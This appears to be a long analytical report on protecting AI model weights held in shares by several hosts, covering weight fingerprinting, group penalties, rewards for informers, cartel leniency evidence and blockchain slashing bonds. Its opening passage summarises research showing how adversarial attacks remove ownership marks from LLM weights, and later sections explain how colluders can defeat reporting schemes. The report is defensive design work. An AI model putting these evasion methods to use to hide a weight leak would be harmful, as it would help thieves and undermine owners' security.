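Storage is manageable for a handful of hosts. Keeping the mark in the file is harder, because a model runs just as well without its mark, whereas a decoder stops working if colluders strip out their keys. A coalition can try to remove the mark by retraining the weights slightly, rounding them, or averaging them with another version. Four colluding hosts in a 3-of-5 arrangement can also rebuild four copies, one for each group of three among them, and compare them to find the marks.

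Published tests suggest that marks survive ordinary use much better than deliberate attack. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 secret prompt-and-reply pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, without making it less useful. The pairs persisted through standard fine-tuning (further training on new examples). In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), some of the same researchers designed attacks for the weaknesses of ten recent schemes and got past the ownership check in all ten, while the models stayed useful. A buyer of stolen weights has the time and motive to do the same. Marks are therefore more likely to expose a careless thief who posts the file unchanged than two companies that planned the sale.

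Even an intact mark doesn't prove that A and B leaked the weights, because the owner made their marked copy, and the owner or one of its engineers could have leaked it to frame them. Letting the hosts choose the mark in secret would prevent that, but hosts that know their mark can subtract it before they sell the weights. To avoid both problems, the owner and the hosts would have to generate the mark in a joint computation whose result neither side sees, and reveal their inputs only when a court orders a comparison. Apparently nobody has built this for model weights.

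### Charging every host when weights surface

The owner could write a contract under which all the hosts pay whenever the weights appear in public, without trying to trace which hosts pooled their shares. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) provides the economic argument for such group penalties. It considers a team whose total output is visible but whose members' individual efforts are not. If the members divide the output among themselves, each receives only part of the benefit of their own effort, so they work too little. This can be fixed by making everyone forfeit their pay whenever output falls below what full effort would have produced. Each member then loses by slacking, and nobody has to find out who slacked. The forfeited money must go to someone outside the team.

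If the rule is applied to hosts, the chance that a host pays the penalty, p, no longer depends on attribution. In the running example, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the product of a 50% chance of detection and a 50% chance of collection. The penalty needed to deter two hosts from a $2 billion sale then falls from $20 billion each to $4 billion each.

But a team in Holmström's model loses output when any one member slacks, while a 2-of-3 secret can leak even if one host behaves perfectly. Suppose host C believes that A and B are both ready to sell. If C refuses, the other two go ahead and C expects to lose $1 billion, a quarter of its $4 billion penalty. If C joins, it expects the same loss but receives a third of the proceeds, about $667 million. All three may therefore sell, although each would be $333 million better off if nobody did. A larger penalty doesn't change C's choice between refusing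 and joining, but it gives C a strong reason to report the others before they sell.

The problem disappears when the threshold equals the number of hosts. Under 3-of-3, C can prevent the leak by refusing, and it refuses because joining would lose it $333 million on average. However, the model then goes offline whenever any one of the three hosts does.

Honest hosts would also pay for leaks they had no part in. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the model leaks from the owner's own systems or staff, or from a cloud company that already holds a whole copy. At p = 0.25, each host expects to lose $10 million a year from such leaks, and the owner will have to cover at least $30 million a year in higher fees. In return, the owner gets a kind of insurance against its own carelessness, which gives it less reason to guard the copies it controls. The hosts can do little to reduce the risk,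 because they can't inspect the owner's systems and the arrangement is safer when they are rivals who share as little as possible with one another.

The owner might even want a leak, since three penalties of $4 billion total $12 billion, which could be more than the model is worth to the owner shortly before a successor replaces it. Holmström recognised that the outsider who collects the money must not be able to influence the result in secret. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, then showed that the outsider could profit by bribing a member of the team to slack. An owner could release the file itself, without bribing anyone. Paying the penalties to a third party would remove most of this temptation.

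Marked copies could narrow the group of hosts that pays. If a leaked file carries the mark for A and B, only they are charged, not C. The contract would still need a rule for unmarked files. Charging all the hosts would make them pay for leaks of the owner's unmarked original, while charging none would let a coalition escape the penalty by erasing the mark.

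## Can hosts be rewarded for reporting one another?

Two hosts that pool their shares may leave no trace for the owner to follow, but each knows who its partner was. If the owner pays for that information, one host can identify the other. The informer needs evidence that a judge can check and that nobody could fabricate against an honest host, and must earn more by reporting than by staying silent.

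Early designs either relied on colluders being careless or punished key-holders who hadn't colluded. In *SilentDelivery* (2019), several "mailmen" hold keys to a message to be delivered later, and each posts a deposit. If two of them swap keys, either can report the other and collect from its deposit, but this works only if they hand over the keys themselves. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019) accepts evidence that somebody rebuilt the secret early. The evidence doesn't show who did it, so the scheme destroys all the deposits except for the informer's reward. *F3B* (Zhang, Merino and colleagues, 2023), which hides blockchain transactions behind a shared key, requires the key-holders to post collateral worth more than they could gain by reading transactions early. Gong, Henry and colleagues, in their paper on private database queries, made colluding servers race to prove what they had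 learnt, but their method works only when every server has to take part.

### Making the colluders produce evidence

Dziembowski and colleagues designed secret sharing with snitching so that rebuilding the secret gives at least one colluder a proof against another. With two hosts, it works as follows:

1. The hosts lock deposits in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which acts as the judge.
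2. Host A picks a random string, say 0110, and host B picks 1011. Writing a 1 wherever the two differ gives 1101, which neither host knows.
3. The owner picks a shorter string, say 10. The owner and the hosts jointly compute a hash of 110110, a fingerprint made with a one-way function. They all send it to the judge, which checks that the copies match.
4. The owner encrypts the secret with a key derived from its short string and sends the result to both hosts.

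To recover the secret, someone has to combine the hosts' strings into 1101 and append 00, 01, 10 and 11 in turn until the fingerprint matches. That person then knows 110110 and can send it to the judge, which computes one hash, confirms the match, and seizes the other host's deposit. An honest host is safe even if the owner and all the other hosts conspire against it, because they would have to guess its string.

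The real strings are much longer, and the scheme repeats the procedure many times. It works only if the search is quick on one machine but impractically slow inside a joint computation, where nobody would see the combined string. The search therefore has to be large. If colluders could jointly compute a trillion hashes, an ordinary rebuild would need about eight trillion, which takes a little over two hours at a billion hashes a second.

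For other thresholds, such as 2-of-3, the scheme sets up separate puzzles for each pair of hosts. A proof against host B comes from a puzzle that B took part in, so an uninvolved host C keeps its deposit. But if the colluders let one host do the whole search, only that host obtains a proof. Dziembowski and colleagues suggest paying informers from the dishonest hosts' deposits and leave others to set the amounts.

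### How large the reward should be

Suppose hosts A and B would each make $1 billion by pooling their shares and selling the weights. Each has posted a $3 billion bond. The first to report the other keeps its own bond and receives $500 million from the other's, and the rest goes to a third party. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. Assume for now that the informer also keeps its $1 billion from the sale. In billions of dollars, they end up with:

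| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A +1, B +1 | A −2, B +1.5 |
| **A reports** | A +1.5, B −2 | −0.25 each on average |

Whatever B does, A is better off reporting, and the same is true for B. Both can work this out beforehand, so they don't pool, because they would expect to lose $250 million each on average.

In this example any reward above zero makes reporting better than silence. A large reward is counterproductive, because money paid to the informer reduces what the two hosts lose between them. For pooling to be unprofitable, the bond has to exceed the reward by more than $2 billion, or twice what each host gains:

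| Informer's share of the other bond | Bond needed from each host |
|---|---|
| 5% | $2.1 billion |
| 25% | $2.7 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion |
| 90% | $20 billion |
| 100% | no amount is enough |

The reward matters more if reporting costs the informer its $1 billion from the sale, for example because the buyer pays only after a year without a scandal. The reward must then exceed $1 billion for reporting to pay more than staying silent. An owner that can't predict how a buyer would pay needs both a reward above $1 billion and a bond above $3 billion. That is still much less than the $10 billion per host that the same sale required when the owner had to rely on a one-in-five chance of tracing the leak.

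Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025) give the general condition in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*. Pooling doesn't pay if (P + S − R) / 2 > V, where P is the penalty, R is the reward, V is the gain from pooling, and S is the fee for honest service, which a guilty host forfeits. The table uses this rule without the fee.

### Protecting hosts that did nothing

Gong and colleagues' scheme rewards the first host to prove that it knows something substantial about the secret, and fines all the others. Under 2-of-3 sharing, if two hosts pool their shares and one reports, the innocent third host is fined too. This does no harm as long as the threat of being reported and fined deters hosts from pooling. But the threat works only if at least two hosts in every group that could rebuild the secret care about money. Suppose a foreign state controls host A and is willing to lose A's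 bond. Host B can then pool with A, report first and collect the reward, while host C is fined for a leak it had no part in.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in their model, no effective mechanism can rule this out under ordinary threshold sharing, where any host can replace any other. Their alternative limits which groups can rebuild the secret. In one arrangement, seven hosts form seven groups of three, and any two hosts share exactly one group, so if two hosts report, the judge knows who the third was.

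For groups of two, the owner could give hosts A and B one pair of shares, and C and D a separate pair. A report from A then implicates only B. This arrangement is less reliable, because losing one host from each pair takes the model offline, whereas 2-of-4 sharing fails only after losing three hosts. A host that doesn't care about money can still tempt its partner to pool shares, but the other pair no longer loses money as a result.

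False reports need their own deterrents. Gong and colleagues fine hosts for wrong guesses, and mix shares of random decoy secrets with the real ones so that a host can't easily pass off outside knowledge as the result of collusion. An owner might also tell one host the secret and split the reward for a false report. This is unprofitable only if the owner pays the other hosts more in total fees than the reward is worth. With three hosts and a $1 billion reward, the owner would have to pay each host over $500 million. It is cheaper to generate the shares in a joint computation that hides them from the owner.

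### Hosts that deal repeatedly or share a parent company

A host that expects to pool shares with the same partner again loses future income by reporting that partner. Gong and colleagues consider this case, but the two conditions they give for an open-ended series of secrets can't both hold. Ignoring fees, one requires the penalty to exceed the reward and the other requires the reverse.

The payoffs in their paper still allow a comparison between keeping silent and reporting. Suppose the owner releases a new model every year, and A and B can make $1 billion each from every one. Let d be the value today of a dollar received next year. If A keeps silent, its future gains are worth d / (1 − d) billion dollars. If A reports B, A gets the reward once and B never pools with it again. At a discount rate of 8%, the future gains are worth $12.5 billion, so the reward must exceed that and the bond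 must exceed $14.5 billion. If there is also an even chance each year that the arrangement ends, the reward needs to be only about $0.9 billion.

If the hosts know when their relationship will end, the result is the same as for a single sale. Both would report in the last year, so they wouldn't pool their shares then. That leaves no future gains to protect in the year before, so they would report then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Owners can't easily set the last year of a business relationship in advance, but they could change which hosts hold shares together each time they release a model.

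Common ownership is harder to fix. If one parent company owns both hosts, a report moves the reward from one subsidiary to the other, and the parent loses the rest of the bond. The parent is always better off if both stay silent. Partial ownership has a similar but weaker effect. If A's parent also owns 40% of B, a report that costs B its $3 billion bond costs the parent $1.2 billion, so a $500 million reward isn't enough. The reward would have to exceed 40% of the bond.

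Dziembowski and colleagues treat hosts that would never betray each other as one party, so their scheme doesn't cover such a group once it holds enough shares to reconstruct the weights. Gong (2025), in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion*, adds that if colluders trust one another completely, rewards can at best limit the size of the group, and only when the secret loses value as more people learn it. Stolen weights may lose value this way, since a buyer would presumably pay more for a model that its competitors don't have. But limiting the group's size helps little when two hosts are enough to reconstruct the weights.

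### Colluders who punish informers

Hosts that don't share a parent company can use a contract to deter each other from reporting. In the example with $3 billion bonds and a $500 million reward, A and B could each put $600 million into a fund before pooling, with the money destroyed if either of them reports. An informer would then gain $500 million but lose $600 million. If both stay silent, they recover their deposits and keep the proceeds of the sale.

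*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) calls this smart collusion, because a smart contract could run the fund. The paper proves that colluders can defeat any reward scheme if they can threaten each other with large enough losses. This remains true if reports are anonymous, and even if the judge learns exactly who colluded. An anonymous informer still loses money when a report triggers the destruction of everyone's deposit.

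The owner can make such a fund expensive. In Kelkar and colleagues' proposed mechanism, a single informer receives all the bonds, including those of hosts that didn't collude, but nobody receives anything if there are two or more reports. If each bond exceeds the gain from pooling, each colluder must lock up roughly the excess multiplied by one less than the threshold. With a thousand colluders, an extra $1,000 on each bond forces each of them to lock up nearly $1 million. With two colluders, the multiplier is one, so bonds of $3 billion would force A and B to lock up about $2 billion each, which they would get back.

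Large companies might struggle to hide a $2 billion deposit from their auditors. But they could punish an informer without one by cancelling a supply contract, which looks like ordinary business.

Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the snitching scheme to cover colluders who rely on a trusted third party, such as a smart contract. According to Kelkar and colleagues, that work covers only one way of retaliating against informers.

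### Whether the evidence would exist for model weights

Each design assumes something about what the colluders do or learn:

| Scheme | What the informer presents | What it assumes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SilentDelivery* | The partner's key | Colluders hand over their keys | The partner |
| *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* | Evidence of an early rebuild | A colluder obtains that evidence | Everyone but the informer |
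| Dziembowski and colleagues | The solution to the search | The search is too slow inside a joint computation | The host named in the proof |
| Gong and colleagues | Knowledge of the secret | A host learns something substantial about it | All the other hosts, or those the groups identify |
| Kelkar and colleagues | A proof that another scheme supplies | At least one colluder obtains it | All hosts |

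All of them fail if the colluders can compute together without any of them obtaining usable proof. Kelkar and colleagues mention threshold decryption schemes that aim to prevent this. In *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* (Chiang, David and colleagues, 2024), when colluders decrypt a message without permission, at least one of them necessarily obtains proof that they did so. That wouldn't catch hosts that pool shares of the weights themselves, since they decrypt nothing.

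A different problem with using the snitching scheme for weights is that its hosts can't use the secret until they rebuild it, while hosts serving a model have to compute with the weights continuously. If the owner gives them ordinary shares to compute with, they can pool those shares and skip the search. The scheme would therefore suit a backup copy that nobody runs. Even then, the proofs would no longer be evidence of collusion once the hosts had legitimately rebuilt the backup.

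Gong and colleagues' test, which checks whether a host knows the secret, doesn't require this search. But if complete copies of the weights exist elsewhere, passing the test is weak evidence that hosts pooled their shares. A host that got the weights from a careless employee of the owner could report a conspiracy that never took place and collect the reward from innocent hosts.

If colluding hosts sell the model's answers instead of the weights, a customer might report them. Kelkar and colleagues study a similar problem, in which servers that share a key must record every request in a public log. A customer who can prove they received an unrecorded answer can claim a reward. This works for digital signatures, because anyone can check that the servers' key produced a signature. It fails for answers that need a separate certificate, because the servers can sell the answer and withhold the certificate.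 A language model's reply has the same weakness, because the text alone doesn't prove which model wrote it.

A customer also can't show that a particular request is missing from the log if each entry reveals nothing about the request behind it, a property that Kelkar and colleagues call oblivious leakage. If the judge accepted the claim anyway, customers whose requests were properly recorded could falsely accuse honest servers. Kelkar and colleagues prove that no reporting scheme with oblivious leakage can avoid this problem. Their remedy is to log a scrambled version of each request. This gives up some privacy because anyone who guesses a request can check the guess against the log, and many prompts to an AI model would be easy to guess.

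### What cartel cases suggest

Informers can also provide ordinary evidence, such as emails, payment records and testimony. Competition authorities use such evidence against companies that secretly agree on prices. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has guaranteed immunity from prosecution to the first company that confesses before an investigation begins, provided it meets certain conditions. Like A and B, each cartel member has to worry that another will confess first.

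The evidence on these leniency programmes is fairly encouraging. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, fitted a model to 20 years of American cases and estimated that leniency reduced cartel formation by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. Those figures depend heavily on the model, because undetected cartels don't appear in the data. Brenner (2009), in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, found that the European Union's 1996 programme shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but saw no clear sign that it made cartels less stable.

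Both programmes reduced or cancelled the informer's punishment, whereas the schemes for hosts also pay a reward. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) compared leniency with rewards in a laboratory experiment, *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*. Leniency deterred some cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable. When informers received a reward, prices fell to the competitive level. This supports paying hosts to report each other, although the participants were playing for small sums and couldn't set up a fund to punish informers.

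Cartels are also easier to detect than colluding hosts. Their members have to coordinate prices for years, many managers may know about it, and customers can notice that prices are suspiciously high. Two hosts could pool their shares in an evening with the help of a few engineers. A confession also lets the authorities stop a cartel's overcharging, whereas reporting a leak doesn't recover the weights.

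Those engineers may be easier to persuade than their employers. A $50 million reward means little to a company that has just made $1 billion, but it is more than most engineers earn in a lifetime, and they have no money in the hosts' fund. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A smart contract that accepts only mathematical proof couldn't evaluate an engineer's emails and testimony, so the bond would need a different holder, such as an escrow agent who follows the ruling of an arbitrator. The arbitrator would also have to guard against staff who invent a conspiracy to collect the reward.

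## What do threshold key-holding networks slash for?

Some blockchain networks hold valuable keys in shares and can automatically seize their operators' bonds. They penalize an operator for misusing a key or going offline, but not for quietly giving its share to someone else. One of them, the bitcoin custody service tBTC, used to require its operators to post bonds worth more than the coins they held, but it no longer appears to require any.

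### Two signatures that prove a fault

A proof-of-stake blockchain relies on computers called validators, which propose blocks of transactions and vote on one another's. Each validator locks up a stake, a bond in the network's currency. Suppose a validator signs one version of block 500 in which it pays a merchant, and another in which it keeps the money. Anyone who finds both can send the signatures to the blockchain. A program checks that the same key signed both versions and that the versions conflict, then takes some or all of the stake.

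The signatures are convincing evidence because only the validator has its signing key, so an accuser could not have made them. The program doesn't have to establish why the validator signed twice. The proof can also arrive somewhat late. The Web3 Foundation's *Slashing mechanisms*, a design for the Polkadot network, keeps stakes frozen for eight weeks so that the network can still punish faults discovered after they happen.

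Other misconduct leaves no such proof. A validator can block payments by leaving them out of its blocks, and no program can tell whether it did so deliberately. According to a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, the network's members can still agree among themselves to adopt a version of the ledger in which the accused has lost its stake, but newcomers can't check whether the accusation was fair. Aztec, another blockchain network, has its validators vote on whether to take 1%, 5% or 25% of another validator's stake for offences such as inactivity. A vote can work when the other members saw what happened, but when two hosts pool their shares, only the colluders see it.

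Antoine Rondelet and Quintus Kilbourn's *Mempool Privacy* (2023) applies this distinction to shared secrets. It discusses blockchains that encrypt pending transactions and share the decryption key among a committee of validators. If enough members decrypt the transactions early, they can trade ahead of the users. The temptation is large. In the year to September 2023, Ethereum's validators received over 300,000 ether, worth almost half a billion dollars, from profits made by choosing and ordering transactions.

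Designers of these systems often copy the threshold from the underlying blockchain, for example two thirds, reasoning that users already trust that proportion of validators to agree on blocks honestly. Rondelet and Kilbourn object that double-signing is detectable and attributable, so the threat of losing stake and reputation discourages it, while early decryption "can be neither". A careless coalition could still give itself away through suspiciously well-timed trades. But a validator's good record on blocks is weak evidence of how it treats secrets, since it would lose its stake for cheating on blocks and probably lose nothing for leaking secrets.

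### What slashing does to the price of a bribe

When a fault leaves proof, slashing makes bribery far more expensive. The comparison below follows one by a16z crypto but uses invented figures. Suppose 300 validators each have a stake worth $100,000 and earn $5,000 a year, and an attack needs 100 of them to sign twice. A briber promises each validator $6,000 if the attack fails and $1 if it succeeds. Without slashing, a successful attack makes the currency worthless, so every validator's stake becomes worthless too, even if that validator refused the bribe.

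| | No slashing, attack fails | No slashing, attack succeeds | Slashing, attack fails | Slashing, attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuses the bribe** | $105,000 | $0 | $105,000 | $100,000 |
| **Takes the bribe** | $106,000 | $1 | $6,000 | $1 |

Without slashing, a validator is better off taking the bribe whatever the others do, and the briber can corrupt 100 of them for $100. With slashing, honest validators keep their stakes on the surviving version of the ledger, and those who took the bribe lose theirs. The briber must therefore offer each validator more than $100,000, which comes to over $10 million in total.

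If a host can sell its share without leaving evidence, however, it keeps its $105,000 and gains the bribe, so any bribe leaves it better off. If the leak later ruins the whole network's business, the honest hosts suffer along with the guilty, as in the case without slashing.

Sreeram Kannan, who co-wrote the article, founded the company behind EigenLayer, which has an obvious interest in the argument. EigenLayer lets people reuse ether they have already staked on Ethereum as a bond for other services. A failure at one of those services would hardly move the price of ether, so the bond deters misconduct only if somebody can seize it. EigenLayer nevertheless took deposits for almost two years before it switched on slashing in April 2025. Later that year, it let services redirect seized money, for instance to victims, instead of destroying it. Each service writes its own slashing rules, so one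 that holds secrets in shares could now write a rule against disclosure, but it would still need evidence that a disclosure had happened.

### Bonds worth more than the coins

tBTC is a token on Ethereum that represents bitcoin. In version 1, which Keep Network launched in 2020, a customer sent bitcoin to a wallet whose key three operators held in shares. All three had to cooperate to move the coins. They also posted ether worth 150% of the bitcoin, as described in *KEEP network (Random beacon/ECDSA groups) risk*, a guide by a member of Keep's community. If one bitcoin was worth 50 ether, they locked up 75. Stealing the bitcoin would gain them 50 ether and lose them 75, plus a stake in Keep's own token.

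A bond worth only 1.5 times the stolen bitcoin could deter theft because the thieves were almost certain to lose it. The theft would appear on Bitcoin's public ledger with a signature that only those three operators could have produced together, and anyone could submit that signature to the contract holding the bond. The tBTC whitepaper, reproduced in Keep Network's *Menangani Permasalahan*, calls fraud "proof positive of forbidden behavior" and sets a lighter penalty for missed deadlines.

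The contract couldn't tell which operator had caused a fault, so all three paid. This was reasonable for theft, since none of them could steal without the other two. It was harsher for delays, because all three could lose collateral if one operator's computer failed and the group didn't sign a customer's withdrawal within two hours.

Operators could also lose money without doing anything wrong. The bond was in ether but the coins they held were bitcoin, so a change in the exchange rate could make theft profitable. At 60 ether to the bitcoin, the 75 ether covered only 125% of the coins, and at about 68 it covered 110%. If coverage fell below 110%, or stayed below 125% for six hours, the contract seized the bond and auctioned it for tBTC to protect customers. The auction first offered two thirds of the bond and increased this to all of it over 24 hours. The operators kept control of the bitcoin,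 which made up for most of the loss, but they had to agree on how to divide it. Keep later lowered the 125% limit to 105% and the 110% limit to 101%, according to Keep Network's *Announcing Lower C-ratios tBTC*. Such limits would be hard for an owner of model weights to set, because stolen models have no published market price.

The bonds were also expensive. If operators want a 5% return on the money they lock up, guarding a bitcoin with a 150% bond costs 7.5% of its value every year. For comparison, Threshold Network's *tBTC Bitcoin Bridge* lists current fees of 0.2% to deposit bitcoin and 0.2% to withdraw it. Keep Network's *tBTC v2* says the collateral "throttled" growth and that version 1 had a hard limit of 1,000 bitcoin. Its successor aimed for 100,000, which at the old ratio would have required operators to put up ether worth 150,000 bitcoin.

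Keep Network's *Value bridged versus value locked* attributes the network's limited size to the need for outside collateral. It also reports that no staker had acted maliciously "on-chain" in the network's history, so theft by operators was not why Keep abandoned the bonds. This record is consistent with the bonds having worked, although it covers a short period and a small service.

The plan for closing tBTC version 1 showed how a third party can cancel a bond's deterrent effect. Threshold Network's *tBTC v1 to v2 Migration Roadmap* suggested that if only a little bitcoin was left, the remaining operators could jointly seize it, transfer it to version 2 and forfeit their ether, which the network would refund. For a larger remainder, it described first lowering the collateral requirement to 101%, so that seizing the coins would cost very little. This was a sensible way to close the service,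 but a buyer of model weights could make a host the same offer by agreeing to reimburse any bond it lost.

### From bonds to a list of approved operators

Keep merged with another network, NuCypher, to form Threshold Network, which opened version 2 of tBTC in January 2023. Operators staked the network's own token but no longer had to post ether as collateral for the bitcoin. Threshold Network's *The Evolution of tBTC and the End of Over-Collateralization* describes this change as replacing an economic guarantee with a probabilistic one. A random draw fills 100 seats for each wallet, and the holders of any 51 can move its coins.

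Keep Network had calculated in advance that if a third of 1,000 operators were dishonest, a random draw of 100 to run a wallet would have a 0.0088% chance of producing a dishonest majority. With a new wallet each week, the chance of at least one such majority in a year would be about 0.46%. Keep planned to cover this risk with a coverage pool, an insurance fund with money from outside investors.

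This calculation gives the chance of drawing 51 operators who were already dishonest, but not the chance that somebody bribes 51 operators after the draw, when the blockchain's records show who they are. Random selection would help an owner of model weights even less, because a draw needs a large pool and few companies can host a frontier model.

Version 2 also changed how an accuser proves theft. According to *RFC 1*, the design document, anyone can challenge a signature that the wallet made by submitting it and depositing ether. The operators then have a fixed time to show that the payment followed the rules. If they can't, the contract slashes every member of the wallet and rewards the accuser; otherwise, the accuser loses the deposit. Threshold Network's *Fraud* describes one way to abuse this. The operators regularly sign test messages to show they are online, and a malicious member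 could present one of those signatures as evidence of theft. The contract therefore lets the others defend themselves by showing the original test message.

In 2025 the network moved away from staking too. pdyraga (2025), one of its developers, described a new contract under which operators no longer need a stake and the function that used to seize it only records misconduct. Threshold Network now says in its documentation that the draw follows weights on an approved list and staking is optional, which suggests the change has taken effect. But it still says on its fraud page that the contract slashes each operator's stake, and elsewhere credits stakers with securing tBTC, so a customer could easily overestimate what the operators stand to lose.

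Cost was again a large part of the reason. Goverland, a site that tracks votes on blockchain networks, put the cost of staking rewards at about $12.5 million a year. The network was paying 18 approved operators between $2,000 and $3,000 each a month, or at most $648,000 a year in total. An operator that lost its place would therefore lose at most $36,000 a year in these payments. Threshold Network said in late 2025 that the network guards over $400 million. Reputation and the risk of a lawsuit presumably deter the operators more than the lost fees do.

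The 51-seat threshold also overstates how hard collusion is, because one operator can hold several seats. The *Beta Staker Consolidation & Fund Migration Plan* called for moving over 6,000 bitcoin into wallets run by 20 operators. With equal weights, each operator would average about five seats, so eleven could control a wallet. The plan gave some operators much larger weights, so fewer might be enough.

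Years earlier, Keep Network had considered a similar arrangement in Liquid, a bitcoin service run by a federation of known companies that a defrauded customer could sue, and called relying on reputation a step backward. Threshold now relies on approved operators partly because it can't identify those who misbehave. Threshold Network's *The Path to Permissionlessness* explains that the network's signing method doesn't reveal which members disrupted a signature, so a small group could cause delays without the others knowing whom to exclude. Threshold intends to keep the approved list until it can adopt a design that stays safe with only one honest participant.

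### Which faults cost an operator money

Of these services, TACo, built by NuCypher's team, is the most similar to a host of secret weights. Its nodes hold shares of keys that decrypt customers' data, so a leak would harm confidentiality even if nobody stole any coins. Threshold Network's proposal *TIP-100*, which its token holders approved in 2025, gave TACo about six months to move to a network of its own. During that time, trial runs would test each node's availability, and unreachable nodes would lose their rewards. The rewards were 3.75% a year on up to 15 million tokens, or at most about $14,000 a year at the proposal's price of $0.025 a token. NuCypher might also pay nodes a fixed subsidy, which unreachable nodes would lose too. TIP-100 sets no penalty for leaking a customer's secret.

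Keep also ran a random beacon, in which groups of 64 operators signed messages together to produce unpredictable numbers. Keep Network's *Staking risks* lists the beacon's penalties.

| Service | Faults that cost money | Bond, and what it guards | Proof | Would a leaked key trigger the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep's random beacon | Unrequested signature; over half the group offline for about 90 minutes | 100,000 KEEP tokens at launch in 2020, falling to 10,000 by 2022; guards random numbers | The signature, or a missed deadline | Once somebody signs with it |
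| tBTC version 1 | Unrequested signature; late withdrawal; bond worth too little | Ether worth 150% of the bitcoin, plus KEEP tokens | The signature, a missed deadline or the exchange rate | Once somebody signs with it |
| tBTC version 2, as designed | Spending coins against the rules; late withdrawal | A token stake not tied to the amount of bitcoin | A signature the operators can't justify, or a missed deadline | Once somebody signs with it |
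| tBTC version 2 since the move to an approved list | No automatic fine in the new contract; an operator can lose its place | No stake required; over $400 million in late 2025 | A record of misconduct, then a decision by the network | It would be recorded, but no money seized |
| TACo in its 2025 transition | Failing availability tests | Rewards on up to 15 million T tokens and a possible subsidy; guards customers' data | A failed test | No such rule in TIP-100 |

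Some networks operate without any stake. drand, a public source of random numbers, is run by a group of universities, companies and other organisations that post no bonds. If enough members pooled their shares, they could work out future numbers. The only obstacles are the risk to their reputations and the difficulty of organising the collusion.

For signing services, the last column shows an important difference between keys and model weights. An operator can leak its share of a bitcoin key without immediate punishment, but a thief can't profit from the key without signing a transaction. That transaction is public and shows exactly how much was taken, and its signature could only have been made with the wallet's key. A buyer of stolen model weights can run them on a private computer for years without signing anything or taking money from the owner's account.

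Even with bitcoin, the signature proves that the key was misused but doesn't show who rebuilt it. Under 3-of-3 sharing that hardly matters, because all three shares were needed. Under 51-of-100 sharing, up to 49 seats may belong to operators who did nothing wrong, and the version 2 design slashes them too.

### Who has lost a bond

Ethereum's best-known mass slashings were accidents. In February 2021, Ethereum slashed 75 validators run by the staking company Staked after a technical fault made them sign twice. In September 2025, it slashed 39 validators connected with SSV, a network that splits validators' keys among several operators. Operators had mistakenly left the same keys running in two places, and the key-splitting itself had not failed. These cases show that clear evidence of a fault can be poor evidence of bad intent, though they don't establish what share of all slashings came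 from operator error.

Several networks have softened their rules for this reason. Cosmos' *Concepts* describes a validator whose misconfigured key-storage device signs conflicting versions of many old blocks. Cosmos slashes the validator only for the first and then expels it. According to a16z crypto, Ethereum takes little when a few validators break the rules and much more when many do so together, on the theory that an attack requires more validators than an accident usually involves. That approach would suit model weights badly, because two hosts are enough to leak a 2-of-3 secret but few enough to look like an accident.

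Keep reported that no staker had acted maliciously on-chain. It could rule out theft, because missing bitcoin would have shown, but it couldn't have known whether operators had copied one another's shares and never used them. A network that lists no slashing for disclosure may therefore have had disclosures it couldn't detect.

Slashing is still useful when a host that holds model weights commits a fault that leaves proof, such as signing a false record of which computations it ran, and slashing needs no court. However, honest hosts must tie up capital and may lose it through a software error, and slashing does not punish the leak that the owner fears most.

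Penalties for downtime may make that leak more likely. Threshold Network's *tBTC Signers* asks operators for more than 96% uptime and tells them to back up their key material continually, because losing it could leave customers' coins stuck. It recommends encrypting the backups but sets no fine for careless storage. If a host loses money whenever it goes offline but loses nothing when its share leaks, it has a reason to keep extra copies of the share in more places, and an employee or intruder could steal any of those copies. An owner that slashes hosts for downtime would also need to inspect how they store their backups.

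## How large a bond would frontier weights demand?

Stolen weights have no published price, unlike the bitcoin that tBTC's first operators guarded, and they continue to generate income after the sale. To set a bond, an owner has to estimate the value of a leak over the whole time the weights remain useful and, following Becker's rule, divide it by the probability that the hosts will have to pay.

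### A leak that keeps paying

In their study of committees that share a decryption key, Lin and colleagues divide time into periods, each with its own batch of secret messages. A coalition that sells the key once lets the buyer read the current batch and every later batch under the same key. Let v be what the coalition can earn from one period's messages, and let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. The paper proves that a penalty deters the coalition only if its exposure covers the discounted value of every period that one leak opens. If the key never expires and each period is worth the same, that value is

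v + δv + δ²v + … = v / (1 − δ).

The worksheet sets the coalition's gain per period, v, at $50,000 and the discount factor, δ, at 0.95. The second period is then worth $47,500 to the coalition, the third about $45,100, and the whole series adds up to $1 million. A designer who considered only the first period would set the exposure 20 times too low.

The coalition also chooses when to leak, so what it stands to lose has to cover what a leak would earn when the weights are most valuable. That is probably the day the hosts receive a new model. A later leak would earn less, so the owner might want to return part of the bond as the model ages. A coalition that copied the weights on the first day, and whose sale was discovered a year later, would then lose only what remained of the bond.

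For messages, an easy way to reduce the required exposure is to change the key regularly. In the worksheet, a new key every four periods cuts the exposure from $1 million to about $185,000, and a new key every period cuts it to $50,000. The real sums can be smaller. Lin and colleagues use records of 196,691 attacks in which traders on Ethereum profited from seeing other people's transactions early. The median attack earned $24, so a key that lasted for 32 blocks would need an exposure of about $770. At the largest attack's profit of $20,084, the same key would need about $643,000.

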